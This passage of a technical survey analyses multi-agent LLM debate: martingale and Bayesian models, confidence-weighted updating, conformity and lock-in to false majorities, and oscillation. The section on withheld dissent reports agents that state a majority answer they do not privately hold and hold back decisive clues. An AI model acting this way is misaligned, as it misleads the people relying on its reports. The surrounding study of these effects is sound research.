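Counting also makes poor use of the first round. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time and split four to one between two options, the odds that the majority is right are $(0.6/0.4)^3$, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. A counting agent with weights of 3 to 2 would give the majority's answer 70% if it already favoured that answer and 60% if it did not. If all five agents adopted the majority's answer, their average accuracy would rise from 60% to 68%, the same as a majority vote's. Average accuracy therefore stays flat because the agents count, and other ways of responding to peers can raise individual accuracy at least to the level of the vote.

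The other omission is the content of the arguments. Batra and colleagues showed an agent different versions of a disagreeing peer's message and recorded the odds that the agent would give the peer's answer instead of its own. With Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8, and the reasoning without the answer by about 3.7. Labelling the same text as the agent's own earlier response, instead of a peer's, doubled the odds that the agent would give the answer in that text. Describing the peer as having a strong track record rather than a poor one multiplied the odds by 1.75. In the counting model, each of these messages would add 1 to the weight of the same answer.

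An argument can persuade agents of a wrong answer, so discussion raises accuracy only if the arguments for correct answers are more persuasive than the arguments for wrong ones.

### A theorem on the other side

Hu and colleagues (2025) start from different premises and conclude that discussion can beat a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set their theorem beside the martingale theorem. In Hu's model, each response reflects a hidden concept $\theta$, which might be a way of understanding the question. Given the concept, a response depends on neither the question nor the earlier discussion. An agent that has read the question $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ weighs the possible concepts by Bayes' rule,

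$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta),$$

and answers accordingly. Hu and colleagues also assume a correct seed, meaning that at least one first response fits the true concept better than it fits any false one. They prove that the agents are then more likely to be right in the next round than they would be without such a response. Under further regularity conditions, discussion is more likely to end on the right answer than a majority vote on the first answers.

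The premises differ on how much weight a response gets. Suppose one agent writes a careful derivation that is 100 times as probable under the true concept as under the false one, while four agents give wrong answers, each twice as probable under the false concept. If both concepts were equally likely at first, the odds in favour of the true one become $100/2^4$, or 6.25 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. An agent that only counts answers, and starts with weights of 3 for the truth and 2 against, would add one correct answer and four wrong ones, and its belief in the truth would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

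A correct seed is not enough for this. If the derivation were only five times as probable under the true concept, it would still meet the definition, but the truth would have a probability of 24%. The result that discussion beats the vote therefore depends heavily on the regularity conditions.

Hu and colleagues' first result is compatible with the martingale theorem. In the one-answer example above, an agent's belief rises to 0.67 if the answer it reads is correct and falls to 0.5 if it is wrong, so a correct answer helps a counting agent too. The theorem averages over both cases, while Hu and colleagues consider only the case where the answer is correct. Yoa and colleagues also conclude that the theorems describe different situations. Which one applies to a given discussion depends on whether the agents can recognise sound reasoning well enough to give it more weight than the number of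 agents who support an answer.

### Adding a drift towards truth

Researchers have tried several ways of making beliefs drift towards the truth, mostly on models that were small or dated by late 2026.

Choi and colleagues used the answer key to make any agent that reached the correct answer keep it. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score after five rounds from 0.71 to 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the vote. On arithmetic it reached 0.94, still below the vote's 0.99. Nobody has the key in practice, so the result only indicates how much discussion could gain by protecting correct answers.

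Choi and colleagues therefore used the previous round's majority answer in place of the answer key. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These versions scored 0.75 and 0.76 after five rounds, better than ordinary discussion but slightly below the vote. They can help only on questions where the majority is already right.

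**Confidence that tracks correctness.** Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, let agents attach a confidence score to each answer and count confident answers for more. They prove that the expected belief in the truth then rises, provided that correct answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. Take the agent with weights of 3 to 2 again, and suppose that a correct answer adds 2 to its weights and a wrong one adds 1. Its expected belief becomes

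$$0.6 \times \tfrac57 + 0.4 \times \tfrac36 \approx 0.63.$$

If wrong answers are the confident ones, the expected belief falls to 0.57. Uniform overconfidence does no harm, because doubling the weight of every answer leaves the expected belief at 0.6. But confidence helps only if it tracks correctness within each question. A model that is confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones gains nothing if, on each question, it is equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

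Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to report honest confidence scores and to use other agents' scores. After discussion, the trained agents beat the vote on all eight test sets with Qwen, by 0.2 to 3.9 points, and on seven of the eight with Llama, by up to 6.2. The vote seems to come from untrained agents, so some of the gain may be due to better first answers. But the trained agents corrected more mistakes even when they started from the untrained agents' first answers, which suggests that they also became better at revising.

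Zhu and colleagues also sampled ten first answers instead of five and started the discussion with the set of five that had the most distinct answers. The share of questions on which at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. Selecting answers this way changes only where the martingale starts. The paper's proof assumes that discussion is more likely to succeed when it begins with more distinct answers.

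Agents that count answers would not always satisfy that assumption. If seven of the ten answers are correct and the other three are wrong in different ways, a diverse selection of five keeps all three wrong answers and at most two correct ones, whereas a random selection of five would contain 3.5 correct ones on average. Diversity helps only if agents can recognise the right answer. In the experiments, discussion with diverse answers beat the vote on six of eight test sets with Qwen and five of eight with Llama, but lost on the largest test set with both models.

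**Training for critique.** In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, agents judge what they have read as well as counting it. In each round an agent adds $m$ units of weight on the strength of its own critique, with an expected share $g$ going to the correct answer. If the condition of the martingale theorem otherwise holds and each peer's answer adds 1 as before, then

$$E[p_i(t+1)] = p_i + \frac{m\,(g - p_i)}{S + m + n}.$$

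The belief rises if $g$ is greater than $p_i$, that is, if the critique favours the truth more than the agent's current belief does. Because $S$ grows every round, the same critique shifts the belief less each time. With $S = 5$, $n = 5$, $m = 1$ and an advantage $m(g - p_i)$ that stays at 0.2, the first five rounds add about 5 percentage points and the next five only 2. The agents also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to peak after a few rounds and then decline, and they observed this on three of their four mathematics benchmarks.

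In one experiment, a model solved each problem several times, then read two of its solutions that gave different answers and was rewarded for reaching the right one. Five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way averaged 56.7% accuracy in a vote and 61.6% after one round of discussion. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the figures were 54.2% and 53.6%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with untrained agents, because the vote and the discussion used the same trained model.

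However, the gain was only 0.2 points on the 500-problem benchmark, and much of the rest came from competition exams with about 30 questions each. A vote over independent answers from the trained model, up to 32 per question, averaged 65.0%. That is higher than the discussion's score, but the discussion used ten responses, and the study does not report a vote over ten answers.

In the method of Yoa and colleagues, a leader agent first answers alone. It consults other agents, one at a time, only when the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest doubt. Let $u$ be the probability that the leader is in doubt, $s$ the chance that a peer it consults then supplies a correct seed, and $g$ the resulting gain in accuracy. If consultation does no harm when there is no seed, the leader's accuracy rises by at least $u s g$. With $u = 0.3$, $s = 0.5$ and $g = 0.2$, that is 3 points. This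 arrangement breaks the symmetry that the martingale theorem requires, but the upward drift comes from assuming that $g$ is positive. The result also guarantees a gain only over a leader working alone, which may not be a gain over a vote.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the method scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven, 80.0% for a single agent and 74.8% for ordinary discussion. Its lead over the vote was only four questions, but it used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote and less than a tenth as many as the discussion.

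### What discussion changes in newer models

In a study from autumn 2026 by Batra and colleagues, accuracy after three rounds of discussion was higher than that of the initial vote by 1.2 points with Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by 0.5 points with Llama-3.1-8B, where the margin of error includes zero. This gain came alongside the rise in unanimous mistakes, and it slightly overstates the benefit of discussion, because the vote counted three answers while the discussion generated twelve.

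Batra and colleagues also tested when agents change their answers. They made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Of the Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% of those that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning that agents write after reading their peers' responses seems to elaborate a choice they have already made, which leaves less room for the private critique that Liu and colleagues rely on. The three models tested each have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

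Larger models can be hard to persuade. Qian tested committees that included GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-27B on opinion questions, and varied the tone they were told to use. With friendly instructions, 71–96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10–19% under hostile ones. But in two-member discussions, members switched to another option in only 4–5% of turns. The open-weight models whose probabilities Qian could read still gave their chosen option a probability close to 1 after a peer objected, though Qwen3.8-27B usually went from agreeing completely with its earlier reasoning to mostly agreeing. Accuracy in a group like this would also stay flat, because its members rarely change their answers. Since the study used opinion questions, it can't show whether holding firm was wise.

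Agents may also hide their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model agents whose public statements can differ from their private beliefs. When the majority an agent sees contradicts its belief, the agent withholds its dissent with probability $h$ and states the majority's answer instead. It then comes to believe that answer with probability $k$. If the agent speaks up, its dissent can make agents reconsider. The net correction rate $\gamma$ measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than to the wrong one.

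Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong and only a small minority knows the truth. Each round, the minority loses a fraction $hk$ of its members to the majority and gains a fraction $(1-h)\gamma$ by speaking up. It grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, so the withholding rate must stay below

$$h^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + k}.$$

If agents always reconsider when everyone they see disagrees with them, and reconsidering leads them to the truth 80% of the time and to the falsehood 20% of the time, then $\gamma$ is 0.6. With $k = 0.5$, the critical rate is about 0.55. A positive $\gamma$ means that reconsidering helps more often than it hurts, so the drift towards truth is once again an assumption.

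Mansuri and colleagues tested the prediction with nine language models on tasks that split the clues among the agents, so a group had to pool them to find the answer. These tasks favour discussion more than the benchmarks of Choi and colleagues do, because a vote cannot combine clues. The researchers estimated the withholding rate by comparing each agent's public answer with its answer to a separate query, in which they told it that nobody would see the reply. The private answer is not necessarily what the model "really" believes, but groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above their critical rate. The same pattern held on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, the critical rate was zero because reconsidering did more harm than good.

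Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. When the researchers forced agents to withhold every time, the gain from discussion almost disappeared, which supports the idea that withholding reduces that gain. Preventing withholding helped only one of the four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private.

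Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they adopted the majority's view more readily in private, and discussion helped them more with reasoning switched off. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and hold back clues that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, shared the decisive clues more often and gained more from discussion, even though it used those clues less well.

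## Conformity and lock-in to one answer

Agents that count answers lean towards the majority only as far as the count justifies, so their expected belief does not change. Agents that conform lean further than the count justifies. If 60% of a group favours an answer and each agent then chooses it with probability 65%, the majority tends to grow. Agents follow the larger majority more often in the next round, and the group can end up nearly unanimous whether or not the answer is true.

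### A model borrowed from magnetism

Maya Okawa's *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* models this process with equations from the physics of magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with their neighbours while heat disturbs the alignment. Each agent chooses one of two answers, +1 or −1. The group's leaning $m$ is the average of these choices, so $m = 0.2$ means that 60% of agents chose +1, and $m = 1$ or $m = -1$ means consensus.

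An agent that reads $z$ peers sees choices that add up to about $zm$. Multiplying this sum by the conformity strength $c$ gives the pull of the peers. Adding the agent's own leaning $h$ gives the total pull towards +1, $u = czm + h$, and the pull towards −1 is $-u$. The agent picks each answer with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{pull}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. Its expected choice is therefore

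$$P(+1) - P(-1) = \frac{e^{u/\tau} - e^{-u/\tau}}{e^{u/\tau} + e^{-u/\tau}} = \tanh\frac{u}{\tau}.$$

In a large group the actual average is close to the expected one, which gives the update rule

$$m(t+1) = \tanh\left[\frac{c z\, m(t) + h}{\tau}\right].$$

Suppose first that the agents have no leaning of their own, so $h = 0$. For small $x$, $\tanh x$ is almost equal to $x$, so each round multiplies a small leaning by about $\kappa = cz/\tau$. The leaning dies away if $\kappa < 1$, but if $\kappa > 1$ it grows until the tanh curve flattens out.

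| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| $\kappa = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0 |
| $\kappa = 1.5$ | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

At $\kappa = 1.5$ an even split is still a fixed point, but it is unstable. The stable fixed points are +0.86 and −0.86, where 93% of the agents share an answer. A small initial imbalance determines which one the group reaches.

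The change at $\kappa = 1$ is sharp only in very large groups. The average of $N$ random choices differs from its expected value by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. If 11 agents toss coins, their leaning has an average size of 0.25, compared with 0.025 for 1,000 agents. A small group below the threshold can therefore look as if it has taken a side, and one just above it can switch sides by chance. A small group's typical leaning also increases gradually as $\kappa$ rises, so for most debates between language models, which have three to ten agents, the threshold marks the middle of a gradual change.

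### When a false majority survives

Suppose +1 is the true answer and every agent has a leaning towards it, so $h$ is positive. The results below are calculated from the formula; Okawa does not report them.

A false majority can persist only if the update rule has a stable fixed point with negative $m$. As $h$ grows, that fixed point moves towards zero and then vanishes. It vanishes when the tanh curve only just touches the line $m(t+1) = m(t)$. At that point the slope of the curve, $\kappa(1-m^2)$, equals 1, so $m = -\sqrt{1 - 1/\kappa}$. Putting this value back into the update rule shows that a false majority survives as long as

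$$\frac{h}{\tau} < \sqrt{\kappa(\kappa-1)} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}}.$$

For $\kappa = 1.5$ the limit is $0.866 - 0.658 \approx 0.21$. The last column of the table gives the corresponding accuracy, which is how often such an agent chooses the truth when its peers are evenly split.

| $\kappa$ | Stable leanings if $h = 0$ | Limit on $h/\tau$ | Accuracy at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
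| 1.2 | ±0.66 | 0.06 | 53% |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.21 | 60% |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 74% |
| 3 | ±0.99 | 1.30 | 93% |

So with $\kappa = 3$, a group can stay on a false answer even though each member would be right nine times out of ten on its own.

A group locks in to a false majority only if enough of its first answers are wrong. With $\kappa = 1.5$ and $h/\tau = 0.2$, each agent alone is right 60% of the time, and the false majority is stable at $m = -0.65$, where 82% of agents are wrong. Only groups that start below $m = -0.50$ move towards it, which means that more than three quarters of the first answers must be wrong. If 11 such agents answer independently, this happens in about 0.6% of cases. Lock-in is a greater danger when the first answers are not independent, for example because the agents speak in turn or because somebody has planted a false majority.

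De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, derive the same boundary and test it with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposed positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. In groups of 50 agents, one agent at a time saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. The researchers estimated $\kappa$ and the agents' own leaning for each model and pair, then started groups with 95% of the agents on the side they did not favour. The boundary largely separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the side they favoured. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs lay in the region where a group can get stuck on the side it does not favour.

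A planted majority can have a lasting effect even after it is removed. On one pair of options, 35 agents that never changed their choice converted a group of 50, which did not change back after the researchers removed the planted agents. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The experiment confirms that groups can stay stuck on a choice that goes against their members' leaning, but these are questions of opinion, so the leaning was not towards a known truth.

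### Temperature and mixed groups

Okawa tested the model on 11 language models from five families. In one task, the agents chose between the symbols O and I. In the other, they assigned a job to Jane or John. She also pushed agents towards one option by raising the probability of the corresponding word. Even a weak push produced near-consensus at low temperatures, but not at high ones. Letting each agent read fewer peers also weakened the group's leaning, as the formula predicts.

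However, low temperature can make copies of a model agree without any conformity. If $c = 0$ and $h = 0.1$, the formula gives a leaning of 0.10 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.76 at $\tau = 0.1$, because each agent picks its preferred option more consistently. Agreement at low temperatures is therefore weak evidence of conformity by itself. Agreement that grows from round to round is better evidence, and Okawa observed groups that moved from a modest initial bias to near-consensus within one or two rounds. But when she estimated $c$ from round-to-round changes in the task with names, it was negative for the GPT models. They tended to move away from the majority, which can produce cycles.

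Okawa then turned to more realistic decisions. In one task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed a way to invest $10,000 and revised it over seven rounds. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, one from GPT-3.5 and the other from GPT-4. Temperatures below about 0.5 led to more concentrated investment in the United States and a stronger preference for the judges' own model. They also lowered performance, which she measured by returns relative to a world stock index in the first task and by agreement with human judges in the second. The returns cover only five weeks, so they are weak evidence of the quality of the investments. Agreement with human judges is the better measure and the closest these experiments come to testing for truth.

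Mixing agents weakened lock-in. Okawa estimated $c$ and $h$ from groups of three identical agents (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) and predicted how a group with one of each would behave. The prediction was close. Depending on how hard she pushed the agents, final leanings ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed group. In the two realistic tasks, giving the agents slightly different temperatures reduced bias and improved performance.

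To see why mixing works, suppose $\kappa = 1.5$, half the agents have $h/\tau = 0.7$ and the other half have −0.7. Near an even split, each half responds to the majority with a slope of $1.5\,(1 - \tanh^2 0.7) \approx 0.95$. Because the slope is below 1, a small majority shrinks, whereas it would grow among agents without a leaning. Mixing would hold back a correct majority in the same way, so it protects against shared errors but makes agreement on the right answer somewhat harder to reach.

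It is unclear whether showing agents one another's confidence increases or reduces conformity. Okawa describes an increase in the main text but a reduction in a figure caption.

### How group size matters

If every agent reads all the others, $z$ grows with group size, and so does $\kappa$ unless $c$ falls. With $c$ fixed, the formula therefore predicts that larger groups conform more. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found the opposite for most models in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026).

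Agents chose between two meaningless letters. In each round, a randomly selected agent saw the others' choices and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. All ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the tanh curve closely. In 20 runs with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached consensus, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

Full consensus needs a higher $\kappa$ than a lasting majority does. When almost everyone agrees, each agent still dissents with probability of about $e^{-2\kappa}$, so a group of $N$ has about $Ne^{-2\kappa}$ dissenters at any time. This number falls below 1 when

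$$\kappa > \tfrac12 \ln N,$$

which is the threshold that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia derive. It is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. As the group grows, the threshold rises while the measured $\kappa$ of most models falls, and the two cross at a critical size. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

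*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the critical size to perception. As the list of choices gets longer, models become worse at spotting a narrow majority, but they follow a three-to-one majority at every size tested. If this explanation is right, larger groups find it harder to settle on an answer, but their size gives little protection once most agents share a false one.

Temperature may also matter less than Okawa's formula implies. In the formula, halving $\tau$ doubles $\kappa$, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found no substantial difference between temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. One possible reason is that the models were nearly certain of their reply to any particular prompt, and the variation came from the random order of the list. In that case, sampling temperature would be a poor stand-in for the noise in the equation, and raising it would not reliably prevent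 lock-in.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups whose members meet only in pairs. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and chooses one of two words. It gains 100 points if its partner chooses the same word and loses 50 otherwise. For each of four models, they recorded the probability of choosing each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, which let them simulate large groups without running the models.

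Larger groups became more predictable. Among groups of GPT-4o agents that reached agreement when choosing between "White" and "African", 60% settled on "African" with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Chance strongly affects the outcome in small groups, but in large ones the random choices average out and the models' tendencies determine the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

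Groups did not always settle on the word that agents preferred at the start. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". The tanh model cannot explain this reversal in a large group, because first choices that lean towards +1 and a positive $h$ keep $m$ positive in every later round. The reversal must come from how the agents respond to their own history. So in debate, the accuracy of a model's first answers may not predict where a large group of its copies will settle.

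Flint and colleagues find that large groups settle predictably, while De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia find that they may not settle at all. Agents in the first study see only one partner at a time, so they are not confused by a longer list of choices as the group grows.

### How many changed answers are due to conformity?

Agents change some answers even when they reconsider alone, as they did in Batra and colleagues' control groups. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates such changes from conformity. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of those, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing its peers' answers, and seeing their answers with the reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question.

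| | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Otherwise firm, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing it | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Of the remaining cases, 1,687 never changed and 143 fitted none of these descriptions. Hao and colleagues call the first row instability, since the agents abandoned their answers without any outside influence, and reserve the term "strict conformity" for the second. 37% of answers were unstable. Of the answers that agents kept when they reconsidered alone, 29% changed when the agent saw its peers' answers.

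The instability partly depends on the prompt. On another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, agents changed 9% of their answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider. The instability also varies between models, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on MMLU-Pro.

Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, although about half of the wrong agents that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone had no correct peer to follow. After adjusting for how many peers supported an agent's own answer, 33% of wrong agents with a correct peer switched to a correct answer, while 24% of correct agents with a wrong peer switched to a wrong one. In the tanh model, this means that $h$ points towards the truth on average. But majority votes were only as accurate after full discussion as after solitary reconsideration.

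### From arbitrary choices to checkable answers

Most of the evidence for the tanh curve comes from choices with no right answer, where following the majority is harmless or even sensible. When an answer can be checked, the agent can rely on more than the majority's view, but the model can represent this only as a larger $h$.

Hao and colleagues provide data for a rough estimate of $\kappa$ and $h/\tau$. They used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent was right in 5.6% of cases with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the formula, the log odds of choosing the truth are $2(\kappa m + h/\tau)$. Going from one correct peer to three raises $m$ from −0.5 to 0.5, so the log odds should rise by $2\kappa$. They rose by 3.9, so $\kappa$ is about 2. The average of the two log odds gives an $h/\tau$ of about 0.07, far below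 the limit of 0.53 for that $\kappa$, so a false majority would survive on these questions. The estimate treats all wrong answers as one option and combines easy and hard questions, but it suggests that lock-in is not confined to arbitrary choices.

Models conform more when the false answer is more plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to choose a word to complete a sentence, then told them that up to ten other participants had all chosen a different word. With ten participants, the share of replies giving that word rose by 49 percentage points if the model sometimes gave it unprompted, by 30 points if it was merely close in meaning to the model's favourite word, and not at all if it was far in meaning. Conformity grew up to five participants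 and hardly changed between five and ten, which also suggests that $\kappa$ does not keep rising in proportion to the number of peers.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models adopt a plainly false answer when the rest of the group gives it. They are modeled on the work of the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), two Llama models and gpt-oss-120b almost never followed a unanimous wrong majority. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss began to conform, which suggests that it was reproducing a result it knew. But in Dolan's experiments with images, reported in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), models that were always right alone adopted the group's wrong answers, more often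 when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges rather than children or chatbots.

A large enough $h$ would explain why some models held out, because no majority could then keep them on the false answer. Debate is most useful on harder questions, where agents are unsure and several answers look plausible. But $h$ is small on these questions, so a false majority is hardest to dislodge.

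## Oscillation and sensitivity to small changes

Under some update rules, agents' opinions never settle, even on a false answer. Under others, opinions do settle, but the final answer depends on details as small as the wording of the question.

### Agents who copy each other

Suppose that Alice gives a claim a probability of 0.9, Bob gives it 0.3, and each adopts the other's last answer. After one round they have swapped opinions, and after two they are back where they started. In DeGroot's model the weights are

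$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the agents' average, which stays at 0.6. The eigenvalue −1 belongs to the gap between them, which keeps its size and changes sign every round.

The cycle dies out if each agent keeps a small weight $s$ on its own opinion, which makes the second eigenvalue $2s - 1$. With $s = 0.1$ the eigenvalue is −0.8, so the gap goes from 0.6 to −0.48, 0.38 and −0.31. The agents still swap which opinion is higher every round, but both opinions converge to 0.6. Opinions also converge if only Alice keeps 10% weight on her own, which makes the eigenvalue −0.9.

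If Alice and Bob speak in turn, the cycle ends immediately. If Alice goes first, she adopts Bob's 0.3, and Bob then sees his own answer and keeps it. If Bob goes first, they agree on 0.9. The outcome depends on who speaks first, regardless of whose answer is closer to the truth.

Agents can't average answers such as "Bali" and "Alaska", so self-weight here has to mean the probability that an agent keeps its answer. If two agents each keep their answer with probability 10% and otherwise copy the other's, a round that starts in disagreement ends in agreement with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$, so they take between five and six rounds on average to agree. If one answer is right and the other wrong, they are equally likely to end on either.

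In experiments with language models, some discussions fail to settle, though they don't show clean swaps of this kind. In *MADIAVE* (2025), pairs of models inferred attributes that their input did not state outright. They often agreed within one or two rounds, but in some discussions one or both kept changing their answers. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) paired Llama-3 with Gemma-2 for one to five rounds. Final answers were most accurate after one round, at 79.7%, and Llama's accuracy fell in longer discussions mainly because it got into "dead loops" that made no progress.

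Agents whose answers are close to unanimous can also start to disagree after reading their peers' responses. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of ordinary discussion among three agents raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one dataset and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another. When agents had to state a ground for each claim, the share after discussion was 0.4% on both datasets. One round is too short to reveal a cycle, so these groups might have reached agreement in later rounds.

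The clearest two-step cycle comes from a simpler task than debate. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier more than the one just before it. For example, one sentence about the filibuster began "In this way" in round 7, "In this manner" in round 8 and "In this way" again in round 9. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between four models or four prompts. It also appeared in other reversible tasks, such as translation, where the output can be turned back into the input. Answering a question is not reversible, so the result applies to debate only where agents mostly restate one another.

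### Agents who oppose the majority

The mean-field rule for conformity, $m(t+1) = \tanh[\kappa\, m(t)]$ with $\kappa = cz/\tau$, also covers agents who move away from the majority. For them $c$ is negative. Since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh x$, the rule becomes

$$m(t+1) = -\tanh\big[|\kappa|\, m(t)\big].$$

The size of the leaning changes exactly as it does in a conforming group, but its sign flips every round. If $|\kappa| < 1$, the leaning shrinks to zero. If $|\kappa| > 1$, it grows until the group alternates between $m^*$ and $-m^*$, where $m^* = \tanh(|\kappa|\, m^*)$. With $\kappa = -1.5$, a leaning of 0.20 becomes −0.29, 0.41, −0.55, 0.68 and −0.77, and ends up alternating between 0.86 and −0.86. Nearly everyone in the majority switches sides at once, which creates a new majority on the other side. The result of a vote then depends on whether it is taken after an even or odd number of rounds.

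If the agents also lean towards the truth, the rule has a fixed point $m^*$ on the true side, but the group's leaning still alternates around it as long as the slope there, $|\kappa|(1 - m^{*2})$, is greater than 1. For $\kappa = -1.5$, the alternation stops only when $h/\tau$ reaches 1.52. An agent with that lean towards the truth is right 95% of the time when its peers are evenly split, but only 79% of the time once the group settles, because a correct majority pushes it towards the wrong answer.

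When such agents speak one at a time, the majority shrinks gradually and the group settles near an even split. But taking turns does not stop every cycle. Suppose Alice copies Bob's last answer while Bob contradicts Alice's. If both start at +1, Bob switches to −1, Alice follows him, Bob switches back, Alice follows again, and the cycle repeats forever. *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents* (2024) derives conditions under which opinions are periodic in a two-agent model of this type, where one agent's influence drives the other away.

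It is unclear whether language models behave like this. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa interprets the GPT models' negative $c$ as weaker conformity, and her fits do not show that any group alternated. A cycle requires $|c|z > \tau$, so an agent that reads two peers would need $c < -\tau/2$. In a group that small, chance would often interrupt the cycle.

In the tanh model, opposition to the majority can produce at most a two-round cycle, because the curve always slopes downwards. *Bifurcations in models of a society of reasonable contrarians and conformists* (2015) studies a rule whose curve changes direction, because its contrarians oppose a moderate majority but join an overwhelming one. When they update simultaneously and have enough long-range links, the average opinion oscillates, and as the parameters change, the oscillation becomes more complex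 until it looks chaotic. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start almost together drift apart, although both stay within the same bounds.

### How fast nearly identical discussions drift apart

Suppose two discussions differ only in a detail, and let $D(t)$ be the distance between their opinions in round $t$. If $D(t)$ grows roughly as $e^{rt}$, $r$ is the divergence rate. Plain averaging limits such growth. If each agent's starting opinions in the two discussions are within 0.01 of each other, its later opinions will be too.

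Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, measured $r$ in committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. There were 12 scenarios on subjects such as immigration, health and climate, each with three options. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option. Let $\bar p_i(t)$ be the committee's average preferences in run $i$. With $R$ runs, usually 20, the distance is the average over all pairs,

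$$D(t) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big\lVert \bar p_i(t) - \bar p_j(t) \big\rVert,$$

and $r$ is the slope of the straight line that best fits $\ln D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20.

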